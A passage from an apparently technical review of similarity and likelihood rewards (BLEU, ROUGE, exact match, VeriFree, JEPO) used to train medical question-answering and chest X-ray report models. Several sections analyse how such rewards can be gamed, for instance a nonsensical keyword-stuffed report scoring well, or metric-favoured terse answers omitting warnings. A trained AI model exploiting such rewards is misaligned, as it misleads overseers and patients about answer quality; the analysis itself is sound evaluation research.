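BLEU can be unreliable for short answers even when the reference is also short. In *Querying GI Endoscopy Images*, Parajuli (2025) used supervised training to fine-tune a model on questions about endoscopy images. The model scored 0.87 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, but only 0.21 on BLEU. On yes/no questions, it scored 0.95 on ROUGE-1 and 0 on BLEU, because a correct "no" contains no word pairs for BLEU to count. An earlier baseline had a lower ROUGE-1 score (0.70) but a higher BLEU score (0.38), so the two metrics rank the systems differently.

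An answer can leave out part of the correct response and still get a high ROUGE score. In one of Parajuli's examples, the model named three of the four places where an abnormality was visible and left out "lower-center". If each location counts as one word, that answer gets an F1 of 0.86.

*Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps BLEU in its reward for questions about medical images, but counts only single words because the reference answers averaged about five tokens. Single-word BLEU and ROUGE-1 each make up 35% of the content score, and BERTScore makes up the other 30%. The prompt also includes an instruction not to explain the answer, which amounts to a request for short answers before the reward has any effect.

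### A pass mark for similarity

Med-U1 replaces BLEU with the average of ROUGE-L and what Zhang and colleagues call an exact match score. An answer earns +1 if this average is above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and −1 otherwise. The team also trained versions on ROUGE-L alone, with a threshold of 40, and on the exact match score alone, with a threshold of 70. A separate format reward gives +1 if the response uses the required tags and −1 if it doesn't.

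Answers of very different lengths can pass the ROUGE-L threshold. Under the balanced formula, an answer made only of reference words in the right order passes if it is more than a quarter as long as the reference. An answer containing the whole reference passes if it has fewer than three extra words for every reference word. "Iron deficiency anemia, arrange a colonoscopy" scores 0.67 against the three-word diagnosis, so it would get the same +1 as the diagnosis alone, although it would fail the 0.6 Jaccard threshold.

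Within those limits, however, a complete answer earns no more than one with an important clause missing.

### What the "exact match" score can and cannot be

A footnote in the Med-U1 paper links to Hugging Face's standard *Exact Match* metric. Its code compares whole texts and scores each answer 0 or 1, with options to ignore capitalization, punctuation or numbers. But Zhang and colleagues describe their score as continuous and say it measures "word-level match".

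The exact match score in Med-U1 can't be the percentage of answers identical to their references. An identical answer has a ROUGE-L score of 100, so the average ROUGE-L score for a set of answers can't be lower than the percentage of identical ones. Yet the exact match score is higher than ROUGE-L for all 18 models in the results table. Med-U1-7B, for example, has an exact match score of 73.06 and a ROUGE-L score of 39.19.

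The mixed reward wouldn't make sense with whole-text matching either. Any answer that differed from the reference in more than capitals or punctuation would get 0 for exact match, so its average with ROUGE-L could be at most 50 and it wouldn't pass. A model would almost never match a full-sentence reference that closely.

The score must therefore give partial credit, but the paper gives no formula for it. One possibility is word precision, which would fit the phrase "word-level match" and explain why concise answers score well. The table below applies word precision to the placenta question, counting each ratio as one word. All the answers except "6:01" are invented.

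| Answer | ROUGE-L | Reward from ROUGE-L alone | Average of ROUGE-L and word precision | Reward from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:01 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6:1 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.55 | +1 |
| Placenta | 0.10 | −1 | 0.55 | +1 |
| At term, the ratio is about 6:1 | 0.52 | +1 | 0.76 | +1 |
| The reference sentence, but ending in 1:6 | 0.95 | +1 | 0.95 | +1 |

ROUGE-L alone rejects the correct short answer, "6:1", and accepts a sentence with the ratio reversed. Adding word precision fixes the first error but also rewards "Placenta", because any single word from the reference has perfect precision. Neither reward accepts "6:01", the answer that prompted the change.

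### What each reward taught the 3B model

Zhang and colleagues compared the three rewards on the 3B model:

| Reward for open-ended answers | ROUGE-L | Exact match score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5-3B) | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| ROUGE-L only | 40.32 | 61.46 |
| Exact match score only | 24.06 | 61.75 |
| Average of both | 39.69 | 69.80 |

Med-U1 says that using the exact match score alone made the model overfit to a small set of short reference answers. This is the closest the paper comes to evidence that one of its rewards favoured brevity.

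If the unknown score is word precision, which is a guess, the averages also allow a rough estimate of answer length. Treating each row as one typical answer gives answers that would be about half as long as the references with the ROUGE-L reward, about 40% as long with the mixed reward, and about a quarter as long with the exact match reward. Averages can misrepresent individual answers, but these estimates agree with the team's explanation.

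The two single-metric runs also show the danger of testing a model only with its own reward. Their exact match scores are nearly equal, at 61.46 and 61.75, but their ROUGE-L scores differ by 16 points. A team that trained and tested with exact match alone would not have seen that its model's answers shared much less of the references' wording than those of a model trained on ROUGE-L.

### The length of the reasoning

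Zhang and colleagues say that a length penalty on the reasoning before the answer controls how verbose Med-U1 is. If the user asks for a certain number of reasoning tokens, the length reward is 1 − (difference from the target ÷ α), limited to the range from −1 to 1. The constant α is related to the maximum output length. If α were 1,000, for example, 700 tokens of reasoning against a target of 500 would earn 0.8.

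The length reward is optional. When it is used and all eight answers in a group have the right format but fail the similarity threshold, only the length reward differs between them. The update then teaches the model to hit the target length but nothing about the medical question.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the reasoning length of the 3B model, accuracy on most tasks peaked at around 512 tokens. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on MEDiQ, one of the easier multiple-choice tests. The team suggests that such questions need little step-by-step reasoning and that too much of it can amplify errors. During training, the average length of whole responses rose slightly, fell, then rose and fell again.

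None of these results gives the length of the final answers, which can be short even when the reasoning is long, or the reverse. Med-U1 therefore can't confirm or contradict the fall to seven tokens under the Jaccard reward. Med-U1 describes the answer section as often consisting of "concise factual spans", but that observation comes from training with BLEU, which penalises short answers, so the prompt or the model's behaviour before training is a more likely cause than the reward.

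### Why DeepSeek-R1 scores below a 3B model

The main results are odd if the open-ended scores measure medical ability. The table below shows some of them, with accuracy in per cent for multiple-choice questions and calculations.

| Model | Multiple choice | Calculations | ROUGE-L | Exact match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.64 | 40.16 | 27.45 | 41.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 51.16 | 38.87 | 24.24 | 76.48 |
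| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.01 | 15.41 | 17.22 | 52.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.76 | 22.66 | 19.98 | 60.56 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (7B) | 36.39 | 22.11 | 14.97 | 21.92 |
| Med-U1-3B | 31.48 | 39.07 | 39.69 | 69.80 |
| Med-U1-7B | 37.77 | 57.55 | 39.19 | 73.06 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores far higher than the original Qwen2.5-3B on multiple-choice questions and calculations, and 10 points higher on ROUGE-L, but 11 points lower on exact match. HuatuoGPT-o1 does better than Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from, on multiple-choice questions, but its exact match score is 39 points lower, even though the open-ended questions come from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project. These models are unlikely to know less medicine than a general 3B model. They probably score lower on exact match because they write their answers in a different form.

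Zhang and colleagues attribute Med-U1's high exact match score mainly to the format reward, which trained it to put the precise answer inside the answer tags. The other models had no such training, except for versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on the same data. The paper doesn't explain how the team extracted an answer when a model didn't use the tags. If extra explanation ended up in the scored text, a correct answer could lose many points.

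Output limits may have made this worse. The team limited the open models it ran itself to 2,048 tokens, which could cut off a long chain of thought before the answer. One reasoning model, M1-1K, scored 1.99% on calculations, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.66%. Such a low score suggests that at least some answers were missing or unreadable. DeepSeek-R1 ran through an online service, so this limit may not explain its result.

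Med-U1 improved on tests where wording matters less. The 7B model gained 9 points on multiple-choice questions and 35 on calculations, where the test mostly checks whether a number falls within an accepted range. The model evidently learned something useful, although better formatting may also explain part of these gains. The open-ended scores can't separate medical knowledge from an answer style that suits the metric.

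### Content that neither reward nor test counts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Med-U1 leads in "information coverage and semantic consistency" as well as answer matching. But they tested its open-ended answers only with ROUGE-L and the exact match score, the same two scores that made up the reward. No clinician or judge model checked what the answers covered. Gemini also scored higher than Med-U1-7B on exact match, at 76.48.

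A sample question from the Med-U1 paper shows that ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer far above a correct one. It asks which single drug shrinks tumours in 15–20% of patients with cancer of the oesophagus. The 48-word reference names cisplatin in a first sentence that mostly repeats the question, then adds a sentence about the drug. The first sentence alone, given as an answer, scores 0.65. Replacing "cisplatin" with another drug lowers the score only to 0.62. Both answers pass the ROUGE-L threshold comfortably, while "Cisplatin" on its own scores 0.04 and fails.

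The same problem affects warnings. Suppose a 48-word reference contained a five-word warning and the model reproduced everything else. The answer would have a ROUGE-L score of 0.95 and lose no reward. In the test results, the omission would lower the score on that question by five points, but better matching of ordinary phrases elsewhere could easily offset this. If the model gave a warning that was missing from the reference, it would get no credit for it in training or in the test.

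Repeating the test on new questions wouldn't reveal lost content, because the score would still miss the same things. Detecting it requires a different check, such as a list of facts each answer should contain or a clinician who reads the answers without rewarding wording similar to the reference answer.

### Rewarding recall in MamaReason

An overlap reward can also count what an answer includes without penalising every extra word. Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), in *MamaReason*, used this approach for maternal and child health. They started from the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, fine-tuned it on examples of clinical reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 case descriptions. Their reward is

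R = D/3 + 5F/18 + U/6 + 2M/9,

where D scores the diagnosis, F the critical findings, U the urgency and M the management plan.

The findings score measures recall. When a case contains red flags (signs of danger), a response gets 1 for mentioning at least 75% of the listed findings, 0.4 for mentioning 40% to 75%, and −1 for mentioning fewer. Leaving out most of them can therefore lower the total reward, which has a maximum of 1, by up to 0.56. Treating an emergency as routine also gets a negative urgency score. The reward has no penalty for length or repetition, but extra words can sometimes lower the diagnosis score because it partly uses Jaccard.

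The word matching is crude because it counts a finding as mentioned if any of the finding's words longer than three letters appears anywhere in the response. The word "severe" could therefore earn credit for "severe headache" even if it described something else. A response that mentions half of the recommended actions earns full marks for that part of the management score.

The reward program also searches the model's reasoning for findings and management steps. A model can earn credit for a referral that it considers in its reasoning but leaves out of the answer a clinician sees. If there is no visible answer, the program can take even the diagnosis from the reasoning, so the response can still earn a good reward.

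Unfinished answers were common. Adewuyi and colleagues tested the model on 434 cases with a limit of 3,000 tokens. It failed to give a usable answer in 93 cases before reinforcement learning and 94 afterwards. In nearly all of these, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. The problem was already present after the earlier fine-tuning, and the reward didn't fix it.

An extraction program found a diagnosis in 75 of the 94 unfinished responses. In 35 of those, the model had chosen the same diagnosis at least twice near the end of its reasoning. In one, it repeatedly settled on gastroschisis, a defect in the abdominal wall, and then reconsidered. When the team gave the model up to 512 more tokens to finish, it answered in all 94 cases and got 54 right. Its answer matched the extracted diagnosis in 67 of the 75 cases that had one.

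The model's final answer sometimes omitted details from its reasoning. In one case, the reasoning ended with "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" (heavy bleeding after birth caused by a clotting disorder), but the final answer was only "postpartum hemorrhage". The automatic grader accepted the full diagnosis and rejected the shorter one. The omission matters because a clotting disorder needs its own treatment.

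Two clinicians reviewed 35 selected cases from the model after reinforcement learning. One found that the model had missed critical information in three cases, and the other found this in one different case. They didn't review cases from the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether rewarding recall reduced omissions.

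## Overlap rewards when the reference is long

Many of the problems with overlap rewards so far have come from short references. These rewards have worked best on two other tasks, general assistance and chest X-ray reporting, where references are often a paragraph long. On those tasks, the rewards still push answers towards the reference's length, but this can lengthen answers as easily as shorten them.

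### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tested in *BLEUBERI* whether BLEU favours the answers people prefer. They took 889 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They collected reference answers to each question from several other models, then counted how often users had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

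| Rule for picking the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The two reward models had learned from curated preference data, and BLEU came within a few points of them. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap could even be chance. (The paper's introduction gives the larger reward model 75.6%, which would make the gap smaller still.)

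BLEU agreed with users most when the reference was about as long as the answers. Across the reference models, agreement fell as the difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and BLEU agreed with users only 69.5% of the time when it used Gemini's references.

Chang and colleagues also dropped every pair in which either answer had fewer than ten words, so their test excluded short answers like "IV NS", the kind that caused trouble in medical question answering.

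In a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and coding and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The team thinks this is probably because correct results can take many forms. Medicine has the same problem with quantities, since "0.5 g" and "500 mg" are the same dose but share no words.

### Training on BLEU

The team then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They trained three models on 5,000 prompts from a pool of mostly writing tasks. They chose the prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. The references were 10 to 512 tokens long. People wrote 45 per cent of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. A comparison run used the 8-billion-parameter reward model instead of BLEU. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results on four benchmarks, and the table gives the averages.

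| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model for two of the trained models and slightly better for the third. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same references did at least as well as BLEU for both Qwen models once it ran for as many steps. The gains may therefore come more from good references than from BLEU. Chang and colleagues note that the two methods work too differently for any comparison to be strictly fair.

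Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. They agreed only moderately, so the evidence is weak, but it shows no sign that the model had learned to game the score.

None of the BLEU-trained models gave terse answers. On the benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 686 tokens per answer when trained with BLEU and 554 when trained with the reward model. The 3B model's answers were also longer with BLEU (922 tokens against 701), but Llama's were shorter (578 against 764). The paper gives no lengths for the models before training, so it's unclear whether BLEU lengthened or shortened their answers.

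Longer references didn't always give better results. In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts, the 7B model averaged 45.3 with the original references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's, which was hardly better than no training. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut answers off at 512. Against a reference of average length, even a perfect 512-token answer would have had a brevity penalty of about 0.73.

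BLEU also worked poorly with a chain of thought. When the team told the model to reason first and calculated BLEU only on the final answer, the average fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

The model trained with BLEU scored higher on factual accuracy than the one trained with a reward model. Accuracy was measured with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for support. Its score combines the share of supported claims with credit for making enough of them. On LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored 89.0 and the reward-model version 87.0. On history questions, the scores were 54.2 and 50.5.

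However, VeriScore doesn't check whether the answer as a whole is right. The BLEU-trained model was asked for the age of the world's oldest living person and answered with Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. VeriScore accepted the claim that she was the oldest verified living person but rejected the claim that she was still alive.

### Two clinical scores for X-ray reports

Radiologists' reports suit overlap scores unusually well because they cover the whole image, often in stock phrases, and their "findings" sections can list normal observations as well as abnormal ones. Answering a patient's question is a different task, because the patient asks about one thing and a good answer may have to add something they didn't ask about.

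Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, trained a 7B vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to write chest X-ray reports. They first fine-tuned it on existing reports and then used a variant of GRPO with BLEU-4, the usual version of BLEU, as the reward. They also considered two scores that measure clinical content:

- **CheXpert F1** compares diagnostic labels. A program reads the generated report and the radiologist's report and checks each for 14 categories, such as pneumonia, fracture and pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). A category counts as 1 if the report says it is present. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the reference also has, recall is the share of the reference's positive labels that the model found, and F1 combines them.
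- **RadGraph F1** compares clinical facts in more detail. A program extracts entities, such as "opacity" and "right lower lung", and the relations between them, such as where the opacity is. The score measures how well the entities and relations in the two reports match.

CheXpert F1, as Guo and colleagues use it, does not penalize some omissions. It counts "no pneumothorax", "possible pneumothorax" and no mention of pneumothorax all as 0, so a model could leave out every doubtful finding and most normal ones without lowering its score.

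### The case for BLEU-4 as a reward

The team argued that CheXpert F1 made training unstable. They sampled four reports for each of 2,130 validation images, both before and after reinforcement learning, and found that CheXpert F1 varied widely within each group of four. When they used it as the reward, training repeatedly collapsed early.

The wide variation in rewards doesn't explain the collapse by itself, because GRPO rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread. Another possible cause is that 14 labels cover so little of the text that a report could become garbled in places without any change in its labels.

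BLEU-4 wasn't stable on its own either. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, its reward fell towards zero early in training. With the penalty but without periodic resets to the best version so far, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps.

The objection to RadGraph F1 was that a model could get a high score by stringing keywords together. The paper shows a nonsensical report, beginning "lungs lungs clear clear", that scores 0.750, while a readable, accurate one scores 0.500. BLEU ranks them correctly, giving the nonsensical report 0.029 and the accurate one 0.167. But the table suggests that a model trained on RadGraph F1 did not learn to string keywords together.

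| Reward | BLEU-4 | CheXpert precision | CheXpert recall | CheXpert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.118 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.474 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.123 | 0.529 | 0.440 | 0.480 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.143 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.506 |
| BLEU-4 without the drift penalty | 0.132 | 0.522 | 0.416 | 0.463 |

The RadGraph-trained model's BLEU-4 went up slightly, whereas reports full of repeated keywords would have had very low BLEU scores. But BLEU-4 was the better reward by every other measure in the paper. Training on BLEU-4 also raised RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246. This is the strongest evidence that an overlap reward can improve clinical content, at least as an automatic labeller measures it.

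In the last row, training on BLEU-4 without the drift penalty still improved overlap with the radiologists' reports, but CheXpert precision, recall and F1 all fell below their starting values, a decline that BLEU alone would not have shown.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 gave a sampled report advantages of the same sign. Before reinforcement learning, they did so for 75.6% of samples, so for about a quarter the two rewards would have pushed GRPO's updates in different directions. Agreement rose to 80.5% afterwards. The team takes this as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked, but the samples becoming more alike could also have raised the figure.

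A reward that trains stably may still measure the wrong thing. Recall is the most relevant metric for omissions, and the final model found only 45.5% of the positive labels. Two earlier systems had higher recall, at 50.9% and 52.1%, despite lower F1 scores. Training on BLEU-4 improved precision more than recall, so the model improved mainly at avoiding false positives.

The team also removed reports shorter than 30 tokens before reinforcement learning because they gave the model too little to learn from. Most of the reference answers in the Jaccard experiments were shorter than that.

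### Dropping the word "no"

Some serious errors lower a BLEU score only slightly. In an invented example, the reference report is "The heart is normal in size. There is no pneumothorax. The lungs are clear." The table gives BLEU scores for three other versions, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Report | BLEU-4 | Advantage in a group of these three |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. There is pneumothorax. The lungs are clear. | 0.79 | +0.95 |
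| The reference, followed by "Repeat the film if breathlessness worsens." | 0.67 | +0.43 |
| Heart size normal. There is no pneumothorax. Lungs are clear. | 0.28 | −1.38 |

The first report describes a possible emergency that the patient doesn't have. It contains 13 of the reference's 14 words, and 11 of the report's 12 word pairs also occur in the reference. It scores higher than the second report, which is correct and adds useful advice, and nearly three times as high as the third, which is correct but worded slightly differently. GRPO would reinforce the false report most strongly and discourage the third.

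The penalty also shrinks as reports get longer. Dropping one "no" from the middle of a 100-word report would leave a BLEU score of about 0.97. Long references thus reduce the penalty for a missing "no" for the same reason they reduce the penalty for extra words. CheXpert F1 would count the error as a false diagnosis of pneumothorax, however long the report was.

### When the scores disagree about the winner

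Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, compared exact match with rewards based on the distance between sentences. They convert each sentence in the model's report and the reference report into a vector, then find the nearest sentence in the other report. The Chamfer reward averages these distances in both directions, so it falls when the model adds something unrelated or leaves something out. The Hausdorff reward uses only the largest distance, so a single unmatched sentence can determine the score.

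The team trained three vision-language models on two collections of chest X-rays. The table shows results for one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, averaged over the three models. CheXbert F1 is similar to CheXpert F1 but uses a neural network to assign the labels. "Impressions" are the radiologist's conclusions, which are usually much shorter than the findings.

| Section and score | Before reinforcement learning | Exact match | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
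|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings: BLEU-4 | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.097 | **0.128** |
| Findings: RadGraph F1 | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.218 | **0.219** |
| Findings: CheXbert F1 | 0.495 | 0.473 | 0.498 | **0.515** |
| Impressions: BLEU-4 | 0.156 | **0.203** | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| Impressions: RadGraph F1 | 0.204 | **0.262** | 0.246 | 0.171 |
| Impressions: CheXbert F1 | 0.606 | 0.566 | 0.600 | **0.641** |

On findings, the Hausdorff reward scored highest on all three metrics. On impressions, exact match scored highest on BLEU-4 and RadGraph F1 but had the lowest CheXbert F1, lower than before reinforcement learning. The Hausdorff reward showed the opposite pattern. On ReXGradient, the other collection, exact match also raised BLEU-4 for impressions but lowered CheXbert F1 from 0.734 to 0.692.

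This may be because the impression for a normal X-ray is often a stock phrase such as "No active disease", which a model can reproduce word for word. An unusual abnormality rarely has a wording the model can guess exactly. If every sampled report for such a case gets 0, GRPO learns nothing from its wording, and the normal cases dominate training. The paper doesn't break down its results in a way that would test this.

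One of the new rewards also seems to have shortened the findings. When the 4B Qwen model was trained on MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-1 was nearly the same with the Chamfer reward as with a reward for correct format alone (0.401 and 0.398). But single-word BLEU, calculated over the whole test set, was 0.212 with the Chamfer reward and 0.330 without it, most likely because of the brevity penalty. If each set of averages is treated as one typical report, the findings are about half as long as the reference with the Chamfer reward and about three quarters as long without it. RadGraph F1 was still higher with the Chamfer reward (0.240, compared with 0.197), and CheXbert F1 was almost the same, so a model can apparently drop much of its text without losing points on either clinical score. On ReXGradient, the same reward produced no such drop in BLEU.

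Some of the missing text may not have mattered, and the references themselves may omit correct statements. In *SemEnrich*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) point out that radiologists often leave out normal observations they consider uninformative, so a model that correctly adds "no pneumothorax" loses overlap. Gulluk and Gevaert added plausible normal sentences to the training reports and fine-tuned five models on them. Average RadGraph F1 on the unchanged test reports rose from 25.7 to 27.6 per cent, while adding random sentences lowered it to 22.9. No radiologist checked whether the added sentences were true of each patient.

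### What carries over to questions

FreshQA, a set of general factual questions on which Chang and colleagues also ran VeriScore, is the closest these studies come to medical question answering. The BLEU-trained 7B model wrote much shorter answers than the one trained with the reward model, at 125 tokens per answer against 234. The web searches supported 63.9% of its claims, compared with 56.0% for the other model. But its recall was lower, at 64.0% against 73.6%, even though an answer needs only four supported claims for full recall. The two models' combined scores were almost identical.

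Long references seem to prevent the collapse to a few words seen with Jaccard, and an answer of 125 tokens still has room for a warning or a referral. But the answers may not keep the right content. On FreshQA, the shorter answers contained fewer unsupported claims but also fewer supported ones. VeriScore weights all claims equally, so it would not distinguish a medical answer that left out a drug interaction from one that left out a piece of trivia.

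Changing the references while keeping the questions the same would show how much of the terseness comes from the references. Chang and colleagues did this with references from different models but don't report how long the trained models' answers were. In a medical version, researchers could train one model with reference answers like "IV NS" and another with full explanations of the same treatment, then have clinicians check both models' answers for errors and omissions.

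## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

An overlap reward compares the model's answer with the reference. Most likelihood rewards instead score the model's chain of thought by how probable it makes the reference answer, and ignore the answer the model writes. Extra words in that answer can't lower the reward, so the reward doesn't push the model toward the seven-token answers seen in the Jaccard experiments. But most of these methods also train the model to write the reference answer, so it can still learn a terse style by imitation.

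### Swapping in the reference

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. It can do the same for text that it didn't write, so a program can give it any answer and read off how probable each token was. A likelihood reward uses this as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a chain of thought.
2. The program cuts the text where the answer would begin.
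3. The program inserts the reference answer from the dataset.
4. The model processes the combined text, and the program records the probability of each token in the reference, given everything before it.
5. A formula turns these probabilities into a reward for the chain of thought.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, cut the text just before the closing bracket of the tag that opens the answer. Training became unstable when they cut after the bracket, because the bracket can merge with the next character into a single token.

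Their method, VeriFree, needs no judge model in memory, and they say that scoring the reference adds minimal overhead. But it may save little time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026), training took 58.7 hours with VeriFree, 57.5 with a judge model and 45.2 with exact match.

On the saline question, a likelihood reward can do better than word matching because it can favour the right fluid without needing the model to word its answer like the reference. If the model's reasoning leads to normal saline, the reference "IV NS" becomes fairly probable, even if the model would have written "Administer intravenous normal saline", whereas "IV NS" becomes improbable if the reasoning leads to dextrose.

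### Products, averages and logarithms

The methods differ mainly in how they combine the token probabilities. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities of the reference's n tokens, and let P be their product, the probability of the whole reference. The last two columns of the table assume that every token has a probability of 0.8.

| Reward | Formula | 5-token reference | 200-token reference |
|---|---|---|---|
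| Probability (VeriFree) | P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.33 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-probability | log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −1.1 | −44.6 |
| Mean log-probability | (log P) ÷ n | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The model predicts both references equally well, token by token, but the probability of producing the longer one word for word is so small that VeriFree's reward is practically zero after any chain of thought, good or bad. Taking the logarithm keeps the differences between chains of thought visible. If better reasoning raised every token's probability from 0.8 to 0.85, the log-probability of the long reference would rise from −44.6 to −32.5, while its probability would still be only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

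Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. This limit would allow an answer like "IV NS" but exclude a paragraph of advice to a patient.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) averages the reference answer's token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a single unexpected word, such as a synonym, affects the product too much. In the paper's example, the tokens of a reference have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

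That tolerance is a problem when one word decides whether an answer is safe. Suppose a 40-token reference contains a one-token drug name. If the reasoning leads to the wrong drug and the name's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.01, the mean probability falls by only 0.02, while the log-probability falls by 4.5. Small changes in the probabilities of ordinary words could easily hide the drop in the mean, but not the drop in log-probability.

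RLPR also subtracts a baseline, the mean token probability of the reference when the model answers without reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The baseline is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, unless the lower limit changes some of the rewards. This happens when a chain of thought makes the reference less probable than it is without reasoning. The reward is then zero, whether the probability fell slightly or a lot.

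NOVER, a related method, uses the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so this mean carries the same information as the mean log-probability.

JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced, calculates one value for a whole group of chains of thought. If the reference has probabilities P₁ to P_G after G different chains, the group's reward is

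log((P₁ + P₂ + … + P_G) ÷ G).

JEPO averages the chains' probabilities before taking the logarithm, which reduces the penalty for failed attempts. Suppose one chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average of the two logarithms is −3.5, but the logarithm of the average is −0.8, because one good chain keeps the average high. JEPO scores each chain by taking the group's value and subtracting the value the group would have without that chain. The good chain then gets +6.1 and the bad one −0.7. If each chain were scored by its own log-probability minus the other's, the good chain would get +6.8 and the bad one −6.8.

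### What the update changes

With a likelihood reward, the model writes the chain of thought and also assigns the reference answer the probability used as the reward. Training can therefore raise the reward by making good reasoning more common or by making the reference answer more probable after whatever reasoning the model has written.

This follows from the product rule of calculus. Let π(z) be the probability that the model writes the chain of thought z, and R(z) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of π(z) × R(z) over all possible chains. Its gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to increase it fastest, has two parts:

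∇ Σ π(z)R(z) = Σ π(z) R(z) ∇log π(z) + Σ π(z) ∇R(z).

The ∇log π(z) term is ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes a chain of thought more likely in proportion to its reward. In practice, the methods subtract the rewards of other chains for the same question, much as GRPO does.

The term with ∇R(z) exists because the reward changes with the parameters. If R is the log-probability of the reference, this term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict a given text token by token. The only difference is that the reference follows a chain of thought that the model wrote. If R is the plain probability P, the term is P × ∇log P, the same supervised update multiplied by P.

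Zhou and colleagues see this multiplication as an advantage. In their example, a chain of thought ends with seven apples when the correct answer is six. With a log-probability reward, the supervised part trains the model at full strength to write "6" after reasoning that led to 7, which could teach it to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree gives that update little weight because "6" is improbable at that point. JEPO's group version has a similar safeguard, since it weights each chain's supervised update by the probability of the reference answer after that chain, divided by the group's total. In the example with 0.9 and 0.001, the good chain gets 99.9 per cent of the weight.

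For a 200-token reference, however, multiplying by P removes both the supervised update and the reward for reasoning, so VeriFree learns almost nothing. JEPO's shares, by contrast, always add up to 1, however small the probabilities are. Tang and colleagues also put a separate weight on the supervised part. They found that weights between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short mathematical answers, but longer answers needed about 1.

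RLPR has no supervised part. Its update treats the reward as a fixed number and reinforces the whole response, including the answer that the model wrote before the program replaced it.

### No score for the model's own answer

With VeriFree, RLPR, log-probability and JEPO, the content of the model's own answer doesn't affect the reward, because the program replaces it with the reference answer before scoring. The model therefore can't raise its reward with some tricks from earlier experiments, such as copying the question into its answer or adding more guesses there. A useful warning in the answer can't lower the reward either.

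The supervised part teaches the model the reference's wording, and also its length if the scored text includes the end-of-answer marker. If the reference is "IV NS", the model learns to write those words and then stop. The reference omits the potassium check and the smaller volume for patients with heart failure, so the update makes the model less likely to mention them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset would teach the same omissions.

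The reward for reasoning may add to this. A chain of thought that ends "so give saline, and check potassium before insulin" points towards a longer answer than one that ends "so give saline". The reference "IV NS" will probably be less likely after the first chain, so that chain would get a lower reward even though its medical advice is better. No experiment here tested this, but it follows from scoring a chain by how well it predicts a short reference.

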